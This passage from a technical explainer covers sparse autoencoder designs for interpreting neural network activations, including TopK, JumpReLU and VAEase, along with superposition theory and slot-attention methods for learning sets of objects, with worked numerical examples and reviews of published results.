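The active set is {French, recipe}, with activation sizes 1.5 and 0.5. "Legal text" has a false reading of 0.4 because its direction overlaps with that of "French", and the offset removes it. The offset also subtracts 0.5 from each correct reading, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.2 and the loss is 0.7.

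Reconstruction is also imperfect at full scale. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, each explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, so up to 35% of the variance may be missing from the code. The largest dictionary had a high share of dead latents, compared with roughly 35% in the middle one and 2% in the smallest. The team had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a proxy, having found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents.

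### Rules for choosing the active latents

The L1 penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly, so a researcher who wants about 50 per token has to try several values of $\lambda$. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) notes that training can use the reconstruction loss alone because this rule enforces sparsity by itself. In the example, TopK with $k=2$ and no offsets keeps the readings 2 and 1 at full size and reconstructs $x$ exactly. With $k=3$, it also keeps the false reading of 0.4 for "legal text", which changes the reconstruction to (2.24, 0.68, 0).

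A latent outside the top $k$ doesn't contribute to the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal from the error and can stay dead permanently. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, use a common remedy, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Even so, about 75% of the latents in their TopK dictionary were active less than a tenth as often as they would have been if all latents were used equally.

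BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each one. For a batch of $B$ tokens, it keeps the $kB$ largest activations overall. Suppose $k=2$ and the batch has two tokens, one with activations of 2, 1 and 0.4 and the other with 3, 1.5 and 1.2. The four largest are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, so the first token keeps one latent and the second keeps three, which still averages two per token. The first token loses its activation of 1 because the second token has three larger ones. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, describe the risk of an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with large activations crowd out smaller but more informative ones. Their alternative first scores each latent over the whole batch to pick a pool of candidates, then selects activations only from that pool.

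If a BatchTopK model kept selecting this way after training, a token's active set would depend on the tokens processed alongside it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual solution: estimate a threshold $\theta$ from the activations selected during training, then keep every activation above it. With a threshold of 1.1, each token in the example gets the same active set as before, but that set now depends only on the token itself.

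Two other designs deal with shrinkage by separating the decision to activate a latent from the size of its activation. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) includes both in its summary of existing rules. A gated SAE computes the decision (the gate) and the size with separate functions, and applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and passes any activation above it at full size. With thresholds of 0.5, JumpReLU would turn the readings in the table into 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, removing the false reading without shrinking the correct ones. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the output, so the threshold has no useful gradient and training relies on an approximate one.

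### Why the dictionary can have more features than the layer has dimensions

The five latents in the example share three dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, emphasises that how many features can share a given number of dimensions depends on the method that reads them back. It starts with two features stored in a single number. If both features are zero or positive, one way to do this is $h = x_1 - x_2$. A decoder can then read $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1$ is 0.8 and $x_2$ is 0, both readings are correct. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, $h$ is 0.3 and both readings are wrong.

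If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, such a collision happens on only 1 input in 10,000. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that the ReLU decoder fails to explain approaches zero. A linear decoder explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, deals with the general case: recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. Here the list holds the values of $n$ features, of which at most $k$ are non-zero, and the measurements are the layer's $m$ activations. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to $k^2$ if it has to read back every combination of active features. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that accounts for the activations, can manage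 with a width of about

$$m \approx C\,k\log(n/k),$$

where the constant $C$ depends on the directions and on the accuracy required. For $n = 16{,}384$ and $k = 32$, and leaving out the constant, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 200. Doubling the number of features in the dictionary raises it by 22, whereas doubling the number active at once raises it by 155. A layer's width therefore mainly limits how many features can be active together, and extra features that are rarely active cost very little.

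These guarantees apply to SAEs only loosely. They assume that the feature directions are known, but an SAE has to learn them. They also assume a search for the best sparse explanation of each input, whereas a ReLU SAE's encoder just applies one linear map followed by ReLU. An SAE could therefore miss features that could in principle be recovered from the activations. Shi and colleagues add that storing features is easier than computing them. For some families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

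### How much the active set can encode

The choice of active latents carries information even before anyone looks at the activation sizes. Take a TopK dictionary with 16,384 latents, of which 32 are active. Identifying one latent takes $\log_2 16{,}384 = 14$ bits, so a list of 32 latents takes 448 bits. But the active set has no order, and the same 32 latents can appear in a list in $32!$ different orders, which accounts for about 118 of those bits. The number of possible active sets is therefore given by

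$$\log_2\binom{16{,}384}{32} \approx 448 - 118 = 330 \text{ bits},$$

or roughly $10^{99}$ sets.

A fixed vector whose 32 entries are always in use carries information only in their values. At 8 bits per value, the vector and the dictionary's 32 active latents each have 256 bits of values. The dictionary can convey up to 330 more bits through which latents are active.

That figure is an upper bound, which a dictionary would reach only if every set of 32 latents were equally likely. Real features occur together in predictable ways (a latent for French cheeses is rarely active without one for food), so a typical active set carries less information. Dead latents also lower the bound, which would fall to about 282 bits if 65% of the 16,384 latents were dead.

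### Why an unused VAE latent tends to stay closed

A VAE can also have unused latents, but it usually leaves the same ones unused for every input. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this fixed sparsity in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. SAEs have adaptive sparsity, which means the active set can change from one input to the next.

The difference comes from what an inactive latent sends to the decoder. In an SAE it sends zero, which adds nothing to the reconstruction whatever the latent's direction. In a VAE it sends random noise with variance 1. Suppose the decoder is linear, with direction $w_j$ for latent $j$, and let $\gamma$ be the variance that the model expects in its reconstruction errors, so that a small $\gamma$ makes errors expensive. Apart from terms that do not depend on the codes or directions, the reconstruction loss for one input is

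$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\Big(\|x-W\mu(x)\|^2 + \sum_j \sigma_j^2(x)\,\|w_j\|^2\Big).$$

The sum is the error caused by noise. A latent for legal text might be useful on one input in a hundred, with $\gamma = 0.01$ and a direction of length 1. On a recipe, leaving this latent as pure noise adds 50 to the loss. If the encoder reduces the variance to 0.01, the noise adds only 0.5 and the VAE's penalty on informative latents adds about 1.8. This total of about 2.3 is much lower than 50, so the encoder keeps the latent precise even on recipes, where it serves no purpose.

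The decoder can instead set $w_j$ to zero, which makes the noise harmless. But it uses the same $w_j$ for every input, so the latent is closed on legal texts too. If the feature is rarely useful, closing the latent may well increase the loss less than keeping it open, which adds about 2.3 on every recipe. The latent is therefore either open on all inputs or closed on all of them.

A nonlinear decoder could in principle get around this by reserving some latents to indicate which of the others are in use, like the presence entries in some slot models. Lu and colleagues argue that this is hard to learn, and point out that a decoder powerful enough to do it could overfit by reconstructing a finite training set from a single latent.

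### A gate that closes latents one input at a time

Lu and colleagues' own solution is a hybrid of the two models, VAEase, which multiplies each sampled latent by a gate before it reaches the decoder:

$$\tilde z_j = \big(1-\sigma_j(x)\big)\,z_j.$$

The encoder already computes $\sigma_j$, so the gate requires no new parameters. On a recipe, the legal-text latent has $\sigma_j = 1$, so the gate is 0 and the decoder receives zero. On a contract, $\sigma_j$ might be 0.1, and the gate passes 90% of the signal. The noise term for each latent becomes $\sigma_j^2(1-\sigma_j)^2\|w_j\|^2$, which is zero both when the latent is fully off ($\sigma_j = 1$) and when it is perfectly precise ($\sigma_j = 0$). The latent can therefore be off for recipes without the decoder having to shut it off for contracts too.

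Multiplying by the gate prevents the model from encoding the whole input in the variances and ignoring $z$. If the decoder instead received $\sigma$ as an extra input, the model could do this with little penalty, and nothing would push it towards a sparse code.

The paper supports the design with a theorem about data that lie on several manifolds, which are smooth, possibly curved surfaces that can differ in dimension. Suppose manifold $i$ has dimension $r_i$ and the model has at least $\sum_i r_i$ latents. Theorem 4.5 shows that as $\gamma$ goes to zero, the best possible VAEase solutions have reconstruction error that also goes to zero, and use exactly $r_i$ active latents on almost all inputs from manifold $i$. Corollary 4.6 shows that for some of these datasets, the ordinary VAE's best solutions use the wrong number of active latents on a share of the inputs that does not shrink to zero.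 Both results assume that the encoder and decoder outputs cannot change arbitrarily fast.

The theorem guarantees the number of active latents but not what they represent. The proof constructs a solution that gives each manifold its own block of latents. If one manifold held pictures of cats and another held pictures of dogs, one latent would represent fur colour in cats and another would represent it in dogs. The number of active latents would be correct for both animals, but no latent would represent fur colour in general.

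The theorem also concerns the best possible solutions, which training may not find. Lu and colleagues argue that VAEase has fewer poor solutions where training can get stuck. They prove that, in a simplified setting with the decoder's directions fixed at right angles, the VAEase loss for any single input has one minimum, while the corresponding SAE loss can have $2^d$ for an input with $d$ dimensions. That setting is far from a real SAE, whose directions are learned and overlap.

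### What the tests of VAEase measured

For their simplest test, Lu and colleagues generated 500,000 points on three flat 4-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. Every model had 20 latents. They also trained the models on about 2.1 million activation vectors from a small Pythia language model, where nobody knows the correct number of active latents. The table shows how many active latents they counted in each case. "Log" refers to an SAE with a logarithmic penalty, which approximates a count of non-zero latents more closely than L1 does.

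| Model | Active latents on each 4-dimensional subspace | Average active on language-model activations | Reconstruction error on those activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 87.9 | 48.0 |
| SAE, L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| SAE, log | 8, 8, 8 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| SAE, TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 22.5 | 39.5 |

The VAE kept 13 latents active for all three 4-dimensional subspaces, close to the 12 that the theory predicts from their total dimension. On a harder dataset, with curved manifolds of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, it used between 17 and 21 latents, so its sparsity was only roughly fixed, and its counts were below the total of 30. VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11 for the same manifolds.

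The SAEs also overcounted, even though their active sets can change from one input to the next. For the TopK SAE, for example, Lu and colleagues set $k$ to 4, so at most four latents were active on any one input, but different points on the same subspace activated different groups of four. The synthetic counts are averages over each subspace, so they include every latent used regularly anywhere on it. Adaptive sparsity lets an SAE match its active set to the structure of the data, but in this test the active set also varied where the structure stayed the same.

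On the language-model activations, VAEase had both the fewest active latents and the lowest error. On 200,000 vectors that represent the text of Yelp reviews, it used 16.7 active latents against 30 for TopK and had a lower error. The image results were more mixed. TopK used slightly fewer latents than VAEase on handwritten digits (16.0 against 16.2) and had the lower error on pictures of clothing. However, TopK needed a suitable $k$ to be chosen in advance.

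These results provide little evidence about interpretability, which Lu and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope. They counted active latents but did not examine what the latents responded to. In the language-model test, every model also had only 300 latents for activations with 512 dimensions. A dictionary meant to separate features in superposition has more latents than dimensions, so the test does not show whether VAEase keeps its advantage in the case that matters most for interpreting language models.

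Some evidence suggests that the active sets reflect content. On the clothing pictures, the active sets of two items differed by 0.7 latents on average when the items were in the same category and by 2.1 when they were in different categories, although the model had no access to the category labels. The gap was much smaller for handwritten digits, with averages of 0.3 for the same digit and 0.5 for different digits.

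### Adding noise before the selection

Baker and Li tested a more direct combination, the variational SAE, which samples each latent as a VAE does and then applies TopK. They hoped the noise would limit how much each latent can encode. It would also make nearly identical latents hard to tell apart, which might push the dictionary towards fewer, more general features.

The publicly available implementations don't test this idea, because by default they fix the variance at 1 and skip the sampling, which leaves the model with no noise. The VAE penalty then reduces to $\tfrac12\|\mu\|^2$, and the model is an ordinary TopK SAE with a penalty on squared activations. When Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the initial scale of the decoder, they could no longer detect any difference between the two models.

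A squared penalty does not favour general features. If one latent has an activation of $c$, the penalty is proportional to $c^2$. If two latents with the same direction each have an activation of $c/2$, the penalty is proportional to $c^2/2$, so it favours splitting a feature across duplicates. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

The models reconstructed activations poorly when sampling was switched on. Baker and Li trained them on a one-layer language model, with 256 of 2,048 latents active. An ordinary TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance in the activations, while the sampled version explained 33%. Removing the VAE penalty raised this only to 35%, so the sampling noise caused nearly all of the drop.

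The noise changes which latents TopK selects. TopK ranks latents by activation, and in a trained SAE the typical gap between the 256th and 257th largest activations was 0.0001. The smallest noise the software allowed had a standard deviation of about 0.05, hundreds of times larger. In one trained model, Baker and Li ran the same token through the encoder twice and compared the active sets. The overlap they measured corresponds to about 50 shared latents out of 256, whereas two random selections would share 32. About a quarter of the selected latents had an activation of zero before the noise was added, so they entered the active set purely by chance.

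Less noise helped, but at the lowest setting the model still explained only 75% of the variance. With JumpReLU thresholds, the number of active latents drifted far from its target at high noise levels, to 122 instead of 256 in the worst case. These results come from one small model and one layer, and an active set of one latent in eight is much denser than in most SAEs.

VAEase also uses noise, but it did not collapse this way in Lu and colleagues' tests. It has no ranking step for the noise to disturb, because each latent has its own gate. The gate depends on the variance the encoder computes, so the random sample doesn't affect whether the latent is on. This may explain the difference, but Baker and Li did not test VAEase. Their results also suggest some caution about ordinary TopK codes. With a gap of 0.0001 at the cutoff, a very small change in the input could swap the latents at the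 edge of the active set, even in a model without noise.

### Letting the number of active latents vary

A TopK SAE selects the same number of latents, $k$, for every input, although which latents it selects can vary. Lu and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 probably takes fewer latents to describe than an 8, and they suspect that the fixed $k$ is why TopK had a higher error than VAEase on text despite using more latents. Penalties, thresholds and BatchTopK let the number vary, but they apply the same penalty weight or cutoff to every input.

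Several recent designs adjust the number of active latents more directly. *SoftSAE* (2026) replaces the hard TopK step with a smooth approximation, so the model can learn how many latents to activate for each input. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* uses sparsemax, a function that subtracts the same amount from every reading and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the outputs add up to 1. The number of active latents then depends on how close the largest readings are to each other. For example, readings of 2, 0.8 and 0.4 become 1, 0 and 0, while readings of 2, 1.8 and 0.4 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

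Yao and colleagues' AdaptiveK sets $k$ from an estimate of how complex the text is. GPT-4.1-mini first rated passages from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the activations at a passage's last token. On the smallest language model tested, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and two more flexible predictors did about as well. An S-shaped function converts the predicted score into a value of $k$ between 20 and 320, for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. One passage with a predicted score of 3.2 was allowed 95 latents, and another with a score of 9.2 was allowed 298 and used 242.

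Because of this range, the code's capacity varies widely between inputs. By the same count as before, the choice of active set can carry at most about 219 bits when $k$ is 20 and about 2,270 bits when $k$ is 320.

Yao and colleagues compared AdaptiveK with seven other SAEs on eight language models of up to 14 billion parameters. AdaptiveK had the lowest reconstruction error for a given average number of active latents, and the few baselines that matched its error used more than ten times as many latents. BatchTopK, one of the baselines, also lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, so that flexibility can't alone explain AdaptiveK's advantage.

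The training set was unusually small, however. Yao and colleagues used only the last token of each passage, for a total of 250,000 activation vectors, or about 15 per latent. Models in SAEBench, a standard benchmark, train on 500 million tokens. The baselines in the main comparison used the same small dataset, so the comparison was fair, but methods that do best with little data may not do best with 2,000 times more. A lower error also doesn't show that complexity ratings are the right guide. The rating describes a whole passage, but the SAE reconstructs the activations at a single token, which may be only a full stop even when the passage is long and technical.

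## Sets of interchangeable slots

Different latents in a dictionary are active on different inputs, but each latent keeps the same index. The objects in a picture have no such index, so a network with fixed outputs has to list them in some order. If the objects can move and trade places, no order works for every picture.

### Why a set does not fit into fixed outputs

In Mansouri and colleagues' example of identical balls, a quarter turn moves every ball to its neighbour's place. This is one case of a general difficulty that *FSPool* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019) called the responsibility problem, because each output of a network ends up responsible for one element of the set.

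Their proof needs only two points on opposite sides of a circle. At angle $\theta$ the set is

$$S(\theta) = \{(\cos\theta, \sin\theta),\ (-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)\}.$$

Suppose a network receives an unordered set of two opposite points on the unit circle, at angles $\theta$ and $\theta + \pi$, and lists both correctly, one from each output. Its first output is always $s(\theta)\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $s$ is either 1 or −1. If the first output is (1, 0) at $\theta = 0$, then $s(0)=1$. After a half turn, the points have swapped places, so the network receives the same set as at the start and its first output must again be (1, 0). But $(\cos\pi, \sin\pi)$ is (−1, 0), so $s(\pi)$ must be −1. Since $s$ can only be 1 or −1, it must jump at some angle between 0 and $\pi$. At that angle the two outputs switch points, and each moves the full width of the circle although the set has barely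 changed.

Neural networks usually compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate the jump with a steep transition, and in the middle of it an output is far from both points. Larger sets require more jumps. A regular polygon with $n$ corners looks the same after $1/n$ of a turn, so fixed outputs have to jump at least $n$ times in a full rotation.

The two-point proof establishes a single jump, but Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023) proved in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* that any rule for listing sets of two or more points, in two or more dimensions, is discontinuous at uncountably many sets. Take the rule that lists points from left to right and breaks ties by height. It lists (0, 0) before (0, 1). If the second point moves to (−0.001, 1), it comes first, and both outputs change by about 1. The same jump occurs wherever the first point is,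 so there are uncountably many. If a rule doesn't sort the points consistently, the order of some pair depends on the rest of the set, and that order must flip somewhere as the other points move.

The left-to-right rule has uncountably many jumps, but random points almost never produce one, because jumps occur only when two points have exactly the same horizontal position. A moving object, however, crosses such a position every time it overtakes another one.

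The problem doesn't arise for sets of single numbers, which can be sorted without jumps because two numbers are equal at the moment they trade places. Zhang and colleagues also exclude sets drawn from a finite list of labels, since there is no smooth path from "red" to "blue". A network can give each label its own output and indicate which labels are present. The same is true of a sparse dictionary, because it has a finite number of features. Some object detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, avoid the problem by tying their outputs to preset boxes in the image, which makes the outputs a kind of fixed slot.

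### Matching before comparing

Training a network to output a set also requires a way to score its answers. If the true set is {1, 5}, stored in that order, and the network outputs 5.1 and 0.8, the answer is nearly right. Comparing entry by entry nevertheless gives a squared error of 34.45. A matching loss pairs up the elements first. The Hungarian loss, named after the algorithm that finds the best pairing, is

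$$L_H = \min_\pi \sum_i \|\hat y_i - y_{\pi(i)}\|^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ are the predicted elements, $y_i$ the true ones, and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. Here it pairs 5.1 with 5 and 0.8 with 1, for a loss of 0.05. The Chamfer loss lets each element pick its nearest counterpart in the other set. Let $\hat Y$ be the predicted set and $Y$ the true one, and let $d(a, B)$ be the squared distance from an element $a$ to the nearest element of a set $B$. The loss adds up these distances in both directions:

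$$L_C = \sum_{a\in \hat Y} d(a, Y) + \sum_{b\in Y} d(b, \hat Y).$$

In the example, the Chamfer loss is 0.10 because it counts each error twice. For a set of $n$ elements, the Hungarian algorithm takes time proportional to $n^3$, and the Chamfer loss only $n^2$. But the Chamfer loss can miss differences between sets with near-duplicates, because several elements can share one counterpart. Zhang and colleagues give the example of {1, 1.001, 9} and {1, 9, 9.001}. The Chamfer loss between these sets is almost zero, even though one has two elements near 1 and the other has two near 9. The Hungarian loss is about 64.

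A matching loss stops penalising the network for the order of its outputs, but the jumps remain because each element still has to come from one particular output.

### An autoencoder that keeps the order of its input

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy changes the architecture. Their encoder, FSPool, sorts each feature separately across the set. For the points (3, 1) and (2, 5), it sorts the first coordinates into 3, 2 and the second coordinates into 5, 1, then computes a learned weighted sum of each list. The order of the points in the input doesn't affect the result, and sorting single numbers introduces no jumps. The decoder expands the sums back into sorted lists, then undoes the sorting using the permutations the encoder stored.

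Reordering the input points reorders the output points in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. As the points rotate through a half turn, each output follows its own point, so the outputs trade places just as the points do. Training can then compare outputs with inputs entry by entry, without having to match them first.

The team tested this on about the simplest sets possible, the corners of a regular polygon that had a fixed size and varied only in rotation. The baselines combined an ordinary fixed-output decoder with one of the matching losses. The table gives the Chamfer loss in hundredths, along with the loss from guessing the rotation at random.

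| Corners | FSPool | Fixed outputs, Chamfer loss | Fixed outputs, Hungarian loss | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 1.771 | 0.400 | 19.866 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.274 | 0.251 | 5.112 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 1.272 | 1.266 | 1.271 |

With 16 corners, the baselines produced the same polygon for every input, so they did no better than guessing. Larger layers and longer codes did not help. With four corners, Zhang and colleagues observed the predicted jumps in the baseline's outputs.

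The comparison is somewhat uneven, because FSPool's decoder receives the stored permutations in addition to the code. The permutations alone were not enough, since the model could not learn when the code was always zero. But because the decoder depends on them, it can't easily turn a new code into a new set. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their approach.

### Slot Attention

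With images, the input is a grid of pixels, so the network has to find the objects before it can list them. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on.

A convolutional network first converts the image into $N$ feature vectors, each with information about one patch and its location. The model then creates $K$ slots by drawing $K$ vectors from a single Gaussian with learned mean and variance. At this point the slots contain no information about the image and differ only by chance.

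Next, the model measures how well each patch $i$ fits each slot $k$. It applies learned linear maps to both and takes the dot product, divided by a constant, to get a score $m_{ik}$. It converts the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{m_{ik}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{m_{il}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over slots, so the weights for each patch add up to 1 across the slots. Slots compete in the sense that if one takes more of a patch, the others get less. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 over the patches instead, so every slot could concentrate on the same red circle, and none would have to cover the blue square.

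Suppose there are two slots and three patches, two from the circle and one from the square. The circle's patches have scores of (2, 0) and (1, 0) for slots A and B, and the square's patch has scores of (0, 2). The weights are then (0.88, 0.12), (0.73, 0.27) and (0.12, 0.88). Each slot averages the patches, using its own weights rescaled to add up to 1. Slot A's average comes 93% from the circle, and slot B's comes 69% from the square.

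A small recurrent network, shared by all slots, uses this average to update the slot. The model then repeats the procedure with the updated slots, usually for three rounds in total. Slot B now resembles the square more closely, so it scores higher on the square's patch and lower on the others. In Locatello and colleagues' pictures, the first round still put parts of several objects into one slot, but the slots had largely specialised by the second round.

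Because all slots share the same parameters, reordering the starting slots reorders the final slots and changes nothing else. Two slots that started out identical would stay identical, so the random start is essential. The random start also means no slot is permanently responsible for any object, which, according to Locatello and colleagues, addresses the responsibility problem.

Drawing the starting slots at random doesn't remove the problem completely. Once they are drawn, every later step is a continuous function of the image. If two identical balls make a half turn around each other, the final slots must return to where they began, so at some angle they must describe the scene wrongly. Repeated rounds of attention can make the slots change sharply near that angle, and the angle can vary with the random start. Mansouri and colleagues used SA-MESH, a modified version of Slot Attention,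 in their experiments partly because it can represent discontinuous functions.

To learn without labels, Slot Attention needs a decoder, which turns each slot separately into a small picture and a mask. A softmax over the masks determines how much each slot contributes to each pixel, and training minimises the reconstruction error. Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true objects on three sets of artificial scenes, using a score on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Slot Attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5. A baseline that used an ordinary network instead, and so produced slots in a fixed order, scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1.

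The score of 99.5 excludes one of five training runs, in which the model divided the images into stripes. Earlier models that used the same format for every slot did almost as well on most of these scenes, so the large gap in scores is between models with exchangeable slots and models with ordered ones. Slot Attention's advantage over the most similar model, IODINE, was mainly speed. It trained in about 24 hours instead of seven days on the same number of GPUs.

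### Scenes with fewer objects than slots

Since every slot comes from the same distribution, a user can change the number of slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, then ran it with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. It still separated the objects well. The user has to choose enough slots, though, and some will usually be left over.

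With labels, the model can learn a presence score for each slot, which serves as its confidence that the slot contains an object. If a scene has four objects and the model has ten slots, training adds six empty targets with presence 0, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs each of the ten targets with a slot. Without labels, Slot Attention learned to leave spare slots without an object, but it tended to spread a plain background over all the slots, including the spare ones.

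*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) derives presence from the attention weights. It treats each slot as a Gaussian distribution with a mixing coefficient, which is the slot's average share of the image's patches. In an image with 64 patches, a slot whose weights add up to 0.6 has a coefficient of about 0.01, and the model can discard it for falling below a threshold. This requires no labels, but the coefficient effectively measures area, so a threshold that removes spare slots might also remove a very small object. A labelled presence target avoids this problem because it is 1 whatever the object's size.

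### Photographs

Locatello and colleagues expected their model to perform poorly on images with complicated backgrounds and textures. A model that reconstructs pixels can lower its error by grouping pixels of similar colour, and in photographs these groups often do not correspond to objects.

In results that Kori and colleagues compiled for Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Slot Attention trained on pixels scored 0.222, lower than the 0.247 for cutting every photograph into blocks. The score is the average overlap between each true object and the best-fitting mask, where 1 is perfect.

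The usual solution is to reconstruct something other than pixels. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes DINOSAUR, a model that reconstructs the features that a pretrained vision network, DINO, computes for the image. These features are more similar across the parts of one object than its colours are, which makes the parts easier to group. *FORLA* (2025) also describes recent work as relying on large pretrained models and reconstructing their features instead of the image.

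On Pascal VOC, DINOSAUR scored 0.395 with a simple decoder and 0.44 with a more powerful one. A standard clustering algorithm applied to DINO's features, without learned slots, scored 0.363, so most of the improvement over pixels seems to come from the pretrained features. Replacing ordinary Slot Attention with Kori and colleagues' version raised the score from 0.400 to 0.405 in their own comparison, which is less than the variation between training runs.

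Relying on a pretrained network also has drawbacks. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods cannot adapt the pretrained encoder to the task, because the features must stay stable for the slots to reconstruct them. If the encoder could change, it might output the same features everywhere, which would be easy to reconstruct but useless. The paper also finds that slot models rely too much on low-level features and lack information about meaning. Its two additions, one for each problem, reportedly improve several slot models on simulated and real images.

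Models trained for segmentation can also divide a photograph into objects, so the network that encodes the objects would not have to find them. But the masks have no natural order either, so the network still needs a format in which any position can hold any object.

### When the objects are recoverable

A model can produce good masks on test images without having found the true objects. The impossibility theorem about colour and position applies here too. Without further assumptions, a model could divide the information among its slots wrongly and still reproduce the data. Several groups have identified assumptions that rule this out.

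*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, a car can move without changing the street around it, but its front half cannot move without its back half. The paper measures this complexity using derivatives of the function $f$ that turns latents into pixels.

- With no interaction, $a$ and $b$ never affect the same pixel.
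- With first-order interaction, they can affect the same pixel, but only by adding their effects, as in $g(a)+h(b)$. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b$ is zero.
- With second-order interaction, a term such as $ab$ is possible. Its mixed second derivative is not zero, but all its third derivatives are.

The theorem assumes that different objects interact at most at order $n$ (0, 1 or 2), and that no object can be split into two parts whose interaction is that simple. A smooth, invertible model whose slots also interact at most at order $n$ then recovers the objects, up to the order of the slots and a transformation within each one. For example, if $n=1$ and a pixel depends on the product of an object's size and brightness, a model that put size and brightness in different slots would have to multiply values from two slots, which its decoder cannot do. Technical conditions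 rule out workarounds, such as a change of coordinates that makes the product disappear. The additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues correspond to the case $n=1$.

The same limit on interactions also restricts how a decoder can combine two objects, so much that its behaviour on familiar combinations determines its behaviour on new ones. Brady and colleagues proved this but did not test it.

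They tested whether limiting interactions separates objects. They used a general transformer without Slot Attention and penalised it whenever a pixel drew on two slots at once. For two slots with attention weights $A_1$ and $A_2$, the penalty is proportional to $A_1A_2$, which is 0 for weights of (1, 0) and largest for (0.5, 0.5). They also added the VAE penalty, which discourages unnecessary latents. On simple sprites, agreement between slots and objects rose from 80.5 to 93.7, compared with 89.3 for Slot Attention with its usual decoder. On rendered 3D scenes, it rose from 92.7 to 96.5, compared with 97.0 for Slot Attention. The transformer also reproduced reflections of one object on another, which Slot Attention's usual decoder could not because it draws each slot separately.

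The interaction penalty contributed little to the improvement. The VAE penalty alone scored 92.6 on sprites and 96.6 on 3D scenes, almost the same as both penalties together. The interaction penalty alone scored 82.8 on sprites and 79.2 on 3D scenes, where it did worse than no penalty at all. In theory a model needs both penalties. The experiment doesn't refute that, but it only weakly supports the new interaction penalty.

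Kori and colleagues make their assumptions about the slots instead of the decoder. They combine the Gaussians from all training images into one large mixture and prove that the distribution of the slots is identifiable if it has this form. The decoder must be piecewise linear and satisfy a weak condition on when two codes can give the same image. It does not have to draw the slots separately, which matters because more powerful decoders tend to work better. The guarantee holds up to the order of the slots and a linear transformation with an offset, so the entries inside a slot may still mix colour and position.

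To test the prediction, they trained models with different random seeds, matched the slots, fitted a linear map between the runs and measured the correlation. The correlation was 0.93 on an artificial two-dimensional problem that fits the assumptions. On 3D scenes it was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for ordinary Slot Attention, and on images of rooms it was 0.71, compared with 0.66. Both are improvements, but they are far from the perfect agreement the theorem describes.

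Neither theorem deals fully with interchangeable objects. Brady and colleagues make the usual assumption that different codes give different images, which fails for identical balls. Kori and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder is not strictly invertible because its output doesn't depend on the order of the slots, and they leave the extension to future work. They also exclude objects that partly hide one another.

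Mansouri and colleagues deal with exchange directly, at the cost of needing more information. Their training data are pairs of images in which one property of one object has changed by an amount $\delta$. They assume that the objects occupy separate pixels and share the same kinds of properties. Slot Attention divides the image into objects, and a learned linear map $p$ converts each slot $s_i$ into a short list of properties. Because the slots may come out in a different order for the second image, the loss searches for the pair of slots that best explains the change:

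$$\min_{i,j}\ \|p(s'_j) - (p(s_i) + \delta)\|^2.$$

A fixed vector for four balls with five properties each has 20 entries, and the method that Mansouri and colleagues extend needs 20 independent kinds of change to separate them. Slots reduce this to five because the same map applies to every slot, so the model learns about all the balls from a change to one. In general, slots reduce the number of kinds of change needed for $k$ objects by a factor of $k$.

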